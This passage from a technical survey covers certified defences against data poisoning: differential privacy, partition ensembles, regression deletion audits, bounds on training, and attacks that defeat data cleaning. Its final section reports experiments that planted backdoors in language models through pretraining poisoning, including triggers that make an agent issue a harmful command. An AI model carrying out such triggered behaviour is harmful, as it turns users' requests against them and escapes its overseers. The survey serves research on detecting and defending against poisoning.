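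They also attacked private learners. One learner, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, classified the spinal conditions of 310 patients, and the attack aimed to make it classify ten patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. This succeeded with at most 100 poisoned records. But in general the attacks fell well short of what the theorem allows, so either the bound is loose or better attacks exist.

For deep networks, the usual method is DP-SGD, a private form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step it takes a random batch of examples, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested it on small photographs in which half of one class carried a trigger patch and a false label. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 98.1% of the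 time and accuracy on clean images was 91.24%. More noise lowered both figures, and the amount of accuracy lost to the protection depended on the optimizer.

It isn't clear that privacy itself provides the protection. Razmi and colleagues cite Jagielski and Oprea's objection that the protection may come from settings other than the noise, and their own tests of PATE, another private method, partly support it. PATE trains separate "teacher" models on disjoint parts of the data, then trains a student on their noisy majority vote. Each bad record can influence only one teacher, which would help even without noise.

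Proven bounds for private training have covered very few attackers. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) studies many users who jointly train a model. At a confidence level of 80%, its guarantee covered about four malicious users, and it gave no useful information about accuracy under fairly strong attacks by five or ten.

Much of this weakness comes from multiplying $\varepsilon$ by $k$. Suppose the output is a number with Gaussian noise, and changing one record shifts its mean by at most 0.01 standard deviations. This satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$. For $k = 100$ changes, the group privacy bound allows an event's probability to rise from 1% to about 55%. But the changes shift the mean by at most one standard deviation, which can raise that probability to only about 9%.

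*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this idea to DP-SGD by calculating the effect of $k$ changes directly. It also corrects an earlier analysis that did not account for how the largest possible shift at each step grows with $k$. The resulting bounds are tighter, but computing them requires training many models, and the experiments cover only small image datasets.

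Private training also makes language models less accurate. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 3$ reduced the accuracy of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model, from 90.1% to 75.3% at classifying news articles and from 79.5% to 46.2% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 8 raised the second figure only to 48.3%. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents what was then the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start, and also reports that a gap in usefulness remains between private and non-private models. Even $\varepsilon = 3$ gives almost no worst-case protection against poisoning, since the group privacy bound for ten changed records allows an output's probability to change by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$.

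## Certifying a result on the data in hand

Most of the bounds so far hold with high probability over clean data of a known kind, such as Gaussian points with identity covariance. Someone with a dataset and a result may care more about how far an attack could have moved that result. A certificate is a computed upper limit on that movement, and many certificates need no assumption about where the data came from.

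### Reasoning back from the received data

If an adversary turned $X$ into $Y$ by changing at most $k$ points, then changing at most $k$ points also turns $Y$ back into $X$. The clean data are unknown, but they must be one of the datasets within $k$ changes of $Y$. Call this collection $N_k(Y)$. Then

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(\mathrm{robust}(Y),\,\mathrm{ideal}(X)\big)\ \le\ \max_{Z\in N_k(Y)}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(\mathrm{robust}(Y),\,\mathrm{ideal}(Z)\big).$$

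The right side depends only on $Y$ and $k$, so computing it, or an upper bound on it, gives a closeness bound. The bound has no failure probability $\beta$ because nothing in the argument is random.

Suppose the received numbers are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1,011, and at most one of them is false. Their median is 4. Changing one number can move the median only as far as 2 or 7, so the clean median lies between those values. In the running example, values 100 places from the middle differ from the median by about 0.025 in each coordinate. The clean coordinate-wise median is therefore within $0.025\sqrt{100} = 0.25$ of the received one. This bound is about twice the shift the adversary can achieve, but the calculation holds however the data are distributed.

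For the average, the right side is infinite, because the adversary may have overwritten an arbitrarily large genuine value.

If the adversary can only add points, however, the clean dataset is $Y$ with some points deleted, so we only need to check deletions. If at most one of the five numbers was planted, the clean average is 3.5 if it was the 1,011 and 256 if it was the 1, and the other cases lie in between. The range is finite but very wide, which is appropriate because a single record can change the average so much.

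No certificate can verify $k$ itself. That number has to come from knowing who could touch the data.

### Partition ensembles

For classifiers, the simplest certificate comes from training many models on separate pieces of the data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, build it as follows:

1. Assign each training example to one of, say, 100 parts, using a fixed function of the example's own content.
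2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give a new input to all 100 models and return the label with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, so it changes at most one model and one vote. If a vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. So if the winner has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, changing the answer takes at least $(a-b)/2$ insertions or deletions.

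If the models vote 80 to 20, this limit is 30. An attacker who makes 29 changes can bring the vote no closer than 51 to 49. With 30 changes, the attacker can force a 50 to 50 tie, and the result then depends on the rule for ties.

The part an example is assigned to must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to the parts in turn, in the order they arrived, one new example at the top of the list would move every later one into a different part, and all 100 models could change. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds.

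Replacing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion. The old example may have been in part 3 and the new one may go in part 57, so a single replacement can flip two votes. The 80-to-20 vote is therefore guaranteed to survive 14 replacements, but 15 can produce a tie. Strong contamination at 1% of 10,000 examples means 100 replacements, which can flip up to 200 votes. Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to survive that only with at least 400 models, each trained on about 25 examples.

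A model trained on so few examples is often poor. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column shows the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly labelled and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes withstood |
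|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

On MNIST, single models trained on 20 digits each are right about half the time, but a vote among 3,000 of them is right 93% of the time. The 509 changes amount to 254 replacements, or 0.4% of the data, because each replacement counts as a deletion and an insertion. On photographs, nine changes are less than 0.02% of the data, and adding models weakens the guarantee because accuracy falls too fast.

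The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels. Each flip then affects only one part, and because the defender trusts the images, all the models can share features learned from them without labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 89.02%, and the predictions for half of the test images do not change when 392 labels are flipped.

These certificates apply to each input separately, so they hold even if the attacker designs a new attack for every test image. They also cover backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, because one can count the votes on the image that contains the trigger. If the margin is large enough, the ensemble would have given that image the same label after training on clean data, though the label may still be wrong.

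*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later obtained larger certificates by using each example to train several models in a planned pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least $m$ clean examples, no learner given $n$ examples can tolerate more than on the order of $n/m$ poisoned ones. A partition ensemble with $n/m$ parts of $m$ examples reaches that order if its base models need as little data as possible, so rearranging the parts may not gain much more. For example, if 100 examples are enough for a task, 10,000 examples make 100 parts, which withstand at most about 50 changes.

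Another approach is to analyze the base models themselves. Counting votes alone means assuming that one flipped label in a part can flip that model's vote. If every model provably withstands two flips in its own part, changing 30 votes takes at least 90 flips. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) computes such thresholds exactly, in polynomial time, for sufficiently wide neural networks. With robust base models, a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. The method doesn't yet cover networks of ordinary width.

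The newest results concern graphs, such as networks of papers that cite each other, where labels are scarce. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), splitting the labels of one such network into 100 parts lowers accuracy in the absence of an attack to just over 20%. Adding the models' own predictions to their few labels generally brings it back to between 70% and 80% and also raises certified accuracy. If the attacker can alter both labels and links, only about ten parts are practical, and almost no predictions can be certified against even one change.

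### Audits of a regression by deletion

Partition ensembles require training in a special way. For least squares, one can audit the ordinary fit. An audit measures how far a chosen coefficient can move when somebody deletes any $k$ records and refits:

$$\Delta_k = \max_{|T| = k}\ \big(\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{\text{without }T}\big),$$

where $T$ is the set of deleted records and $\hat\beta$ is the coefficient of interest. Economists usually want to know how many deletions would reverse its sign. By the symmetry argument, the same number covers an attacker who plants records. If reversing the sign takes more than $k$ deletions and at most $k$ records are false, the genuine records alone give the same sign. The audit doesn't cover an attacker who also removes or overwrites genuine records, since those could have contained anything.

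Trying every set is impractical. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that refitting without each possible set of four records out of 400 would take 33 years at one second per fit. They instead give each record a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the coefficient changes as each weight falls. The sum of the largest rates approximates $\Delta_k$. They then delete the records with those rates and refit to get the exact result for that set. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, deleting a single household out of 16,500 reversed the sign of the estimated effect on profits.

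This procedure can prove that a result is fragile but not that it is stable, because it may miss a smaller set of records. Records can have a large combined effect even if deleting any one of them has little effect. For example, two extreme records may both keep a fitted line in place, so that the line barely moves unless both are deleted.

With a single explanatory variable, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve the problem exactly. Let $x_i$ be the variable, $r_i$ the residual (the response minus its fitted value), and $C$ the sum of all the $x_i^2$. Deleting $T$ changes the slope by

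$$\frac{\sum_{i\in T} x_i r_i}{C-\sum_{i\in T}x_i^2}.$$

This change exceeds a given $t$ exactly when $\sum_{i\in T}(x_ir_i + t x_i^2) > tC$, so for any fixed $t$, the best $k$ records to delete are those with the largest $x_ir_i+tx_i^2$. The algorithm picks those records, sets $t$ to the change from deleting them, and repeats until the set stays the same. In tests this took three rounds on average and at most six, and the method handles a billion records.

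Konrad and Kuschnig applied it to seven microcredit trials. Deleting one record reverses the sign in two of them, and deleting 15 is enough in all seven. In the Mongolian trial, a method that deletes one record at a time found a clearly worse set because it could not undo an early choice. If the regression includes other variables, Konrad and Kuschnig's method first subtracts what those variables predict and doesn't repeat this step after each deletion, so the result is exact for the simplified regression but not necessarily for a complete refit.

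The exact problem is much harder with several variables. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, allow fractions of records to be deleted, which can only lower the number needed. They solve this version in time $n^{O(d^3)}$ for $d$ variables, and under a standard assumption no exact algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows with $d$. Practical versions of their algorithms determined the number to within a factor of two for most regressions on Boston house price data with pairs of variables. Some conclusions survive deleting half the data. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, still found it hard to rule out small influential sets with three or more variables.

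Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, made this possible for hundreds of variables by giving up exactness. Rescale the inputs so that $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ is the identity, and let $e$ be the direction of the coefficient. For a deleted set $T$, write $A = \sum_{i\in T}x_ix_i^\top$ and $b = \sum_{i\in T}r_ix_i$. The coefficient then changes by

$$e\cdot(I-A)^{-1}b \ \le\ e\cdot b + \frac{\|Ae\|\,\|b\|}{1-\|A\|}.$$

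The term $e\cdot b$ is a sum with one number per record, so its largest value is the sum of the $k$ largest numbers. The other term accounts for the change in the covariance. We can bound the lengths in it using the inner products between pairs of records, without trying every set of records. The resulting bound on $\Delta_k$ holds for every dataset and is nearly exact for well-behaved ones.

The bound is useless if deleting $k$ records can remove a whole category, such as all the data from one country, because $\|A\|$ then reaches 1. Rubinstein and Hopkins treat categories separately to avoid this. Their main example is a study that uses satellite images of lights at night to examine whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. Its dataset has 3,895 records and 209 variables, over 200 of which mark categories.

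Earlier heuristics had found 110 records, 2.8% of the data, whose deletion reverses the study's conclusion. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that at least 29 deletions are necessary, using a computation that took 25 seconds. The minimum is therefore between 29 and 110, and 28 or fewer planted records could not have produced the sign of the result. For one regression on cash transfers in Mexico, with 4,543 records, the proven lower bound matches the size of a known set, so the minimum is exactly 5. The method stores several tables with an entry for each pair of records, which limits it to about 30,000 records on an ordinary large computer.

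The fact that a few deletions can reverse a result doesn't prove that anybody tampered with the data. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) reports that the influential records in the study of night lights come from only a few countries and years, and are therefore highly correlated. For the cash transfers, classical robust regression multiplies the number of deletions needed to reverse the sign by roughly two to six.

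### Enclosing every model that training could produce

For a neural network there is no formula for the effect of a deletion, but one can follow the training step by step. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. Both start at the parameter's initial value. At each step they compute limits $g_L$ and $g_U$ on the average gradient, allowing for any parameters within the current limits and any permitted change to the current batch of examples. With step size $s$, the limits then become

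$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - s\,g_U, \qquad \theta_U\leftarrow\theta_U - s\,g_L.$$

When the computation ends, the limits enclose every parameter vector that a permitted attack could have produced. If the computation starts from the received data and the permitted changes are reversible, the limits also enclose the parameters that clean data would have given.

To certify a prediction, one computes the range of each label's score over the whole enclosure. If one label's lowest score is higher than every other label's highest score, no permitted attack could have changed the prediction.

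The enclosure can never shrink, because each step adds $s(g_U-g_L)$ to its width, even when real training would bring different runs closer together. For example, suppose gradient descent with $s = 0.1$ is used to find the average of a list of numbers, and attacks can move that average within a range of width $h$. The gradient at $\theta$ is $\theta$ minus the data's average. If two real runs on differently attacked data are $w$ apart, they are at most $0.9w+0.1h$ apart after the next step, so runs with the same starting point never differ by more than $h$. The enclosure's width instead grows from $w$ to $1.1w+0.1h$ at each step and reaches about $116h$ after 50 steps.

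The excess arises because the method treats the same parameter as two different numbers. To update the lower limit, it subtracts the gradient for the largest possible $\theta$ from the smallest possible $\theta$, although no single run has both. In a network, the method also picks the worst examples to corrupt separately for each parameter, which no real attack could do. The limits on a network's output tend to loosen exponentially with its depth.

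Sosnin and colleagues therefore get useful bounds mainly with large batches, few passes over the data and small networks. The limit on corrupted examples applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. If the attacker can insert any data, training must also cap the length of each example's gradient, because otherwise one example could widen the enclosure without limit.

In one experiment, the last layers of an image classifier were fine-tuned on retinal scans in batches of 6,000, of which 3,000 showed a newly added disease. When only the labels could be corrupted, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 scans per batch could be mislabelled. The method's extra computation is typically less than that of the training itself. On MNIST with flipped labels, however, the method never gave a better guarantee than a partition ensemble of 3,000 models.

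*Abstract Gradient Training* extends the method to shapes other than boxes. Polytopes (regions with flat sides) can represent how two parameters change together, and mixed-integer programs can give even tighter bounds. Both need much more computation, and solving the mixed-integer programs is NP-hard. All versions assume that the clean run would have used the same starting weights, settings and order of examples. This settles which clean network to compare with, but limits the certificate to that one run.

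### Predictions with a robustness level

The certificates so far limit how much a result could have changed, so a learner that does not use its data satisfies all of them. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, also require the result to be correct. For each input, their learner returns a label and a level $\eta$, and the label must be correct if the adversary changed at most a share $\eta$ of the training data.

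Certifying that a predicted label is correct is impossible without an assumption about the truth. The assumption here is that some classifier in a known set labels all the clean data correctly. After the attack, this classifier is wrong on at most a share $\eta$ of the received examples. The learner therefore looks at every classifier in the set with an error of at most $\eta$ on the received data. If they all give a new input the same label, that label is correct.

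Suppose the inputs are 1,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true rule labels everything above some threshold as positive. A threshold of 0.5 fits the received data perfectly. A new input of 0.53 can be negative only if the true threshold is at least 0.53, which would make about 30 of the received labels wrong. The learner can therefore return "positive" with a level of 2.9%. For an input of 0.501, the level is practically zero.

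In general, one can find the level by adding many copies of the new input to the training set, first with one label and then with the other, and each time checking how well the best classifier fits the rest of the data. Finding the best classifier can be slow, but Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for linear classifiers under a broad class of bell-shaped distributions.

The requirement leaves many inputs without a useful level. For linear classifiers with boundaries through the centre of a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud, an error of up to 1% allows a tilt of up to 0.031 radians. The earlier calculation, which gave 8% of inputs for a tilt of 0.01, gives about a quarter for a tilt of 0.031. The learner can't certify those inputs at $\eta = 1\%$, even with unlimited data and an adversary who changes nothing.

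Balcan and colleagues prove that no other learner can do better on inputs where low-error classifiers disagree, because two possible clean datasets would require different labels and neither label could be certain. If the learner's assumptions hold, an adversary can't make it confidently wrong, but can lower the level of corruption it certifies against for a chosen input.

If no classifier in the set is perfect on clean data, the guarantee is weaker. The learner can then be confidently wrong, but only on inputs that every low-error classifier in the set also gets wrong.

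### A limit on the average loss

A defender choosing between cleaning methods may care more about overall accuracy than about single predictions. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the average loss under any attack that adds at most $\varepsilon n$ points to $n$ clean ones. The defender discards every point outside a permitted region $R$, then picks the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the smallest total loss on the rest.

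Let $F$ be the average loss on the clean points, $\ell(\theta; z)$ the loss on a single point $z$, and $\theta_0$ any fixed parameters. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the surviving bad points can only raise the total. And $\hat\theta$ has the smallest total, so $\theta_0$ does no better. Therefore

$$F(\hat\theta)\ \le\ F(\hat\theta) + \frac1n\sum_{\text{bad }z}\ell(\hat\theta;z)\ \le\ F(\theta_0)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{bad }z}\ell(\theta_0;z)\ \le\ F(\theta_0)+\varepsilon\max_{z\in R}\ell(\theta_0;z).$$

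The last expression no longer depends on the attack. One can choose $\theta_0$ to minimize it, which is a convex problem for the usual losses of linear classifiers.

For the average in the running example, with loss $\tfrac12\|x-\theta\|^2$ and a region of radius 13 around the clean average, the smallest value of the bound is $50+0.01\times84.5 = 50.845$. This exceeds the loss without an attack, which is 50, by 0.845. That excess would allow the estimate to move by 1.3, but adding 100 points within the region can move it by at most 0.13. The bound is loose here because it includes the loss on the bad points, which stays large however well the model does on clean data.

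The limit on the damage can be much tighter for classifiers, and calculating it also produces a candidate attack that often comes close to that limit. With simple data cleaning, an image dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s and another of dogs and fish resisted attack. For IMDB film reviews, adding 3% corrupted data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

The bound is approximate because it assumes that the dataset is large enough for the loss on new data to match the loss on clean training data, and that discarding unusual clean points has little effect on the model. It is simplest when the permitted region is fixed. If the defender computes the region from the received data, an attacker can move the region too, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes attacks that got past such cleaning. Because $F$ is the loss on clean data, the calculation helps to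 choose a defence on trusted data before an attack, but can't certify a dataset that may already be corrupted.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it limits | Attacks covered | Cost | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition ensemble | Change of label on one input | Any insertions and deletions, up to a number | One model per part | 60,000 images, 3,000 models |
| Deletion audit, one variable | Shift of one coefficient, exactly | Planted records | A few passes over the data | A billion records |
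| Deletion audit, many variables | Shift of one coefficient, from above | Planted records | Grows as $n^2$ | About 30,000 records |
| Interval bounds on training | Range of every parameter | Changes to a number of examples per batch | Up to about twice ordinary training | Small networks and final layers |
| Prediction with a robustness level | Wrong label on one input | Any change to a share $\eta$ | Repeated refitting | Mainly theory |
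| Bound on the average loss | Average loss, approximately | Additions that pass the cleaning step | One convex problem, on clean data | Linear classifiers with two labels |

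## Testing the premises against real attacks

A proof that the output is within $r$ of its target depends on premises that the proof itself cannot establish. Even a certificate assumes a maximum number of corrupted points without verifying it.

### A corruption share of 3% instead of 1%

Suppose everyone assumed that 1% of the 10,000 points in 100 dimensions were corrupted, but the adversary changed 300 points, or 3%. This table compares the guarantees at 1% and 3%. The first four rows omit constants and logarithms.

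| Quantity | Formula | At 1% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average after a length check, distance | $\eta\sqrt d$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Exhaustive search, distance | $\eta+\sqrt{\eta d/n}$ | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| Sum-of-squares, distance | $\eta+\sqrt{\eta\sqrt{d/n}}$ | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| Best possible error if only the variance is bounded | $\sqrt\eta$ | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Private learner with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, largest factor on a probability | $e^{\varepsilon\eta n}$ | 2.7 | 20 |
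| Partition ensemble, models needed to protect a unanimous vote | $4\eta n$ | 400 | 1,200 |

Most of the distances double or triple, which a user might tolerate. The privacy factor is cubed, and each of the 1,200 models in the ensemble would train on only about eight examples.

The right-hand column assumes a learner set for 3% corruption. A learner set for 1% may have no guarantee. For example, a trimmed mean set for 1% discards the 100 largest and 100 smallest of 10,000 numbers. If 300 bad values all equal a million, 200 of them remain and move the mean to about 20,000. The filter does better because it keeps deleting until no direction has excess variance. In the running example, its stopping threshold of 1.21 comes almost entirely from sampling noise, so it is nearly the same for 1% and 3%. The key lemma then gives a distance of about 0.22 instead of 0.11.

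*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested wrong assumptions about the corrupted share, using a true share of 20% and assumed shares from 1% to 46%. Most estimators performed almost identically throughout, but one, labelled PGD, got worse when the assumed share was too low. A coordinate-wise trimmed mean also hardly changed, but values as extreme as a million would ruin it, so the result depends on the attacks in the experiment.

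The number of points the filter deletes can show that the assumed share of bad points was too low. The filter's proof relies on each round removing more bad points than clean ones, so with at most 100 bad points it should delete fewer than 200 in total. If it deletes 250, some premise is almost certainly false. The assumed share may also be too low if the estimates for shares of 1% and 3% lie further apart than the sum of their error bounds. Both signs can be absent even when the assumed share is too low, because an adversary can use bad points that the filter never deletes.

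A more direct check is to compare random records with their original sources. If 300 records are all correct, the share of bad records is below 1% with 95% confidence, because $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. Showing that the share is below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million checks. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) gives nearly optimal algorithms for choosing which records to check in a few basic tasks, such as testing whether all values are equally likely. For estimating a mean in many dimensions, it leaves open whether any method does better than checking every record.

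For web text, we also need to know how much planted material reaches the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces HalfLife, which analyzes this by following planted content through web crawling, text extraction and filtering.

### What a learner can do without knowing the share

A learner that doesn't know the share of corrupted data can use the selection rule described for the filter, which multiplies the error by at most three. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) proves this for any robust estimator whose error bound is a known function of the share. The paper also gives a rule that reduces the factor to two but can be harder to compute, and proves that no rule can achieve a smaller factor.

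The argument for the lower limit uses only two runs. Suppose the run for a small share returns 1.01 with an error bound of 0.01, and the run for a large share returns 0 with an error bound of 1. The truth may be 1 if the small share is correct, and −1 if only the large one is. A rule with factor $c$ must give an answer within $0.01c$ of 1 and within $c$ of −1. These two points are 2 apart, so $1.01c\ge2$, and $c$ is at least 1.98. As the smaller bound shrinks toward 0, this limit approaches 2.

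Neither rule gives the size of the error. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed how wide a confidence region must be when the share of corrupted data is unknown, and they also give evidence that computing such a region is hard. For a fast algorithm to reach a diameter of order $1/\sqrt m$ in $d$ dimensions, the number of points must grow like $d$ raised to a multiple of $m$. If the exponent is $m$ itself, a diameter of 0.5 in 100 dimensions takes $100^4$, or a hundred million, points. Finding a defensible upper limit on the share is therefore more practical for most datasets.

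### Genuine points that look like an attack

Suppose nobody attacks the running example, but 100 of the 10,000 points come from patients with a rare condition, who are one standard deviation above the others on every measurement. The variance in that direction is nearly twice the usual level, so the filter deletes these patients' points. Its output is then about 0.1 from the clean average, the same error as the attack would have caused, while the plain average would have had no error.

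Jain and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid such mistakes if it knows neither the corruption share nor the spread of the clean data. Suppose 90% of the received values are 0 and 10% are 21. The clean source may always give 0, with an adversary responsible for every 21, or all the data may be clean, with a true mean of 2.1. Any estimate of the mean is off by at least 1.05 in one of these cases. An algorithm that knew either the share or the spread could achieve an error of order $\sigma\sqrt\eta$. That is zero in both cases, because the first has no spread and the second has no corruption.

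An analyst can check the assumption about the shape of the clean data by looking at which records the learner deleted. If most of them come from one hospital or one year, somebody can compare a few with the original files. If those records are genuine, the assumption was wrong, and the analyst should model that group separately or use a bound with weaker assumptions.

The opposite mistake leaves no deleted records to inspect. Suppose 1% of the genuine values equal 10 and the rest follow a standard bell curve, so the clean average is about 0.1. The adversary replaces every 10 with an ordinary draw from the bell curve, so the received data look Gaussian. With plenty of points, a bound for Gaussian data would put the error at around 0.01, but the actual distance to the clean average is about 0.1. No test of the received data alone can detect the replacement, because a clean Gaussian source could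 have produced the same data.

A trusted sample of 500 values from the same source would help, because it would include at least one 10 with probability 99.3%. Without such a sample, one option is to assume only that the variance is at most 2, which is true here. The best possible error is then of order $\sqrt{2\eta}\approx0.14$, which is a weaker guarantee but consistent with what happened.

### Algorithms that check their own assumptions

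Some learning algorithms can refuse to answer when their assumptions about the data fail. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan began this line of work with *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022). They pair a learner with a tester and require two things:

- If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, such as a Gaussian, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.
- If the tester accepts data from some source with probability at least 1/4, the learner's error on that source is, with high probability, within $\epsilon$ of the best available classifier's.

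Repeating the test makes its result more reliable. The tester only has to rule out departures from a Gaussian distribution that would make the learner fail. It doesn't have to establish that the data are Gaussian, which would be hopeless in many dimensions. The method of Gollakota and colleagues for linear classifiers works this way.

*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) calls such algorithms "self-certifying" and recommends the idea for algorithm design in general. It lists applications outside learning, such as estimating the number of triangles in a graph. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) extends the definition to learners that can query the labels of inputs they choose.

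Assumptions about the labels can also be tested in some cases. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel et al., 2025) gives the first efficient algorithm that either rejects the training set or returns a classifier with a certificate that it is nearly optimal. The algorithm must accept any dataset that comes from the assumed model of inputs and noise.

They also show that certifying an answer can be much harder than finding one. If every label is a fair coin toss, all classifiers are wrong half the time, so any answer is optimal. But to certify this, an algorithm has to rule out a hidden classifier that predicts the labels better, which Goel and colleagues show takes more than polynomial time.

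For corrupted data, these certificates have a further limitation. They compare classifiers on the source of the received examples, which may itself be corrupted. If the clean and received sources differ by at most $\eta$ in total variation, any classifier's error rate differs by at most $\eta$ between them. Applying this once to the learned classifier and once to the best one gives

$$\text{clean error} \ \le\ \text{best possible clean error} + 2\eta + \epsilon.$$

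With $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ both at 1%, the learned classifier is at most three percentage points worse than the best one on clean data. The test replaces the assumption about shape, but the user must still supply $\eta$. The calculation also assumes that the adversary alters the source before the examples are drawn, rather than altering the finished sample afterward.

An adversary who can't cause a wrong answer may still be able to make the learner refuse to answer. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) points out that the original definition lets a learner reject data after even a tiny violation of its assumptions. A few planted points could be enough to trigger a rejection. The same paper discusses tolerant testers, which must also accept data that nearly meet the assumptions.

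### Data cleaning without a proof

Many practical defences have no bound at all. Their designers try some attacks, see them fail, and conclude that the defence works. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang examined five common ways of cleaning data in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The methods remove points that

- lie far from the centre of their class;
- lie far from that centre along the line joining the two classes;
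- fit badly under a model trained on all the data;
- lie outside the few directions that explain most of the data;
- lie far from their nearest neighbours.

Each method discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class before a linear classifier was trained on the rest. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, and added 3% as many bad points as there were clean ones. An attack succeeded only if it substantially raised the test error against every method, each tested separately.

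| Dataset | Clean training points | Error without attack | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or not | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Hardly changed |

The attacks worked because the bad points were coordinated. Points placed close together are one another's nearest neighbours, so the last method does not flag them. The class centres barely move when 3% of the points are bad, so the attacker can work out the permitted distances and stay within them. The attack on the running example passes a length check for the same reason.

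Existing attacks had failed against these defences. On the Enron emails, an older type of attack, adjusted to respect the distance limits, never raised the error above 10%. A defender who tried only that attack would have underestimated the possible damage by more than half. Better attacks could also run much faster. One of the new ones reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds, while another took nearly five hours.

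A failed attack therefore gives only a lower limit on the possible damage:

$$\text{damage from the best known attack} \ \le\ \text{worst possible damage} \ \le\ \text{proven bound}.$$

For the film reviews, the left side rose from 23% error in 2017 to 29% in 2018 at the same share of bad data. For the handwritten digits, an earlier certificate had shown that no attack of this size could do much harm against two of the five methods, and the new attacks did fail against those two. A defence with no proven bound needs testing by people who know exactly how it works and have time to design an attack for it. Even then, they may miss a stronger attack.

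### Poisoned language models

No theorem bounds how far corrupted data can move a language model trained in the usual way, so the main evidence comes from experiments. Two experiments measured backdoors planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is hard to predict, by more than 50.

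The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

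Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used three stages of post-training on clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a particular harmful command whenever a trigger appeared. One kind of trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, and the other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

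The researchers drew 32 responses to each of about 1,000 prompts and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one response contained the command. The table also gives the share of all responses that contained it. The figures are averages over three training runs, measured after all clean post-training.

| Trigger | Model size | Prompts with at least one success | Individual responses |
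|---|---|---|---|
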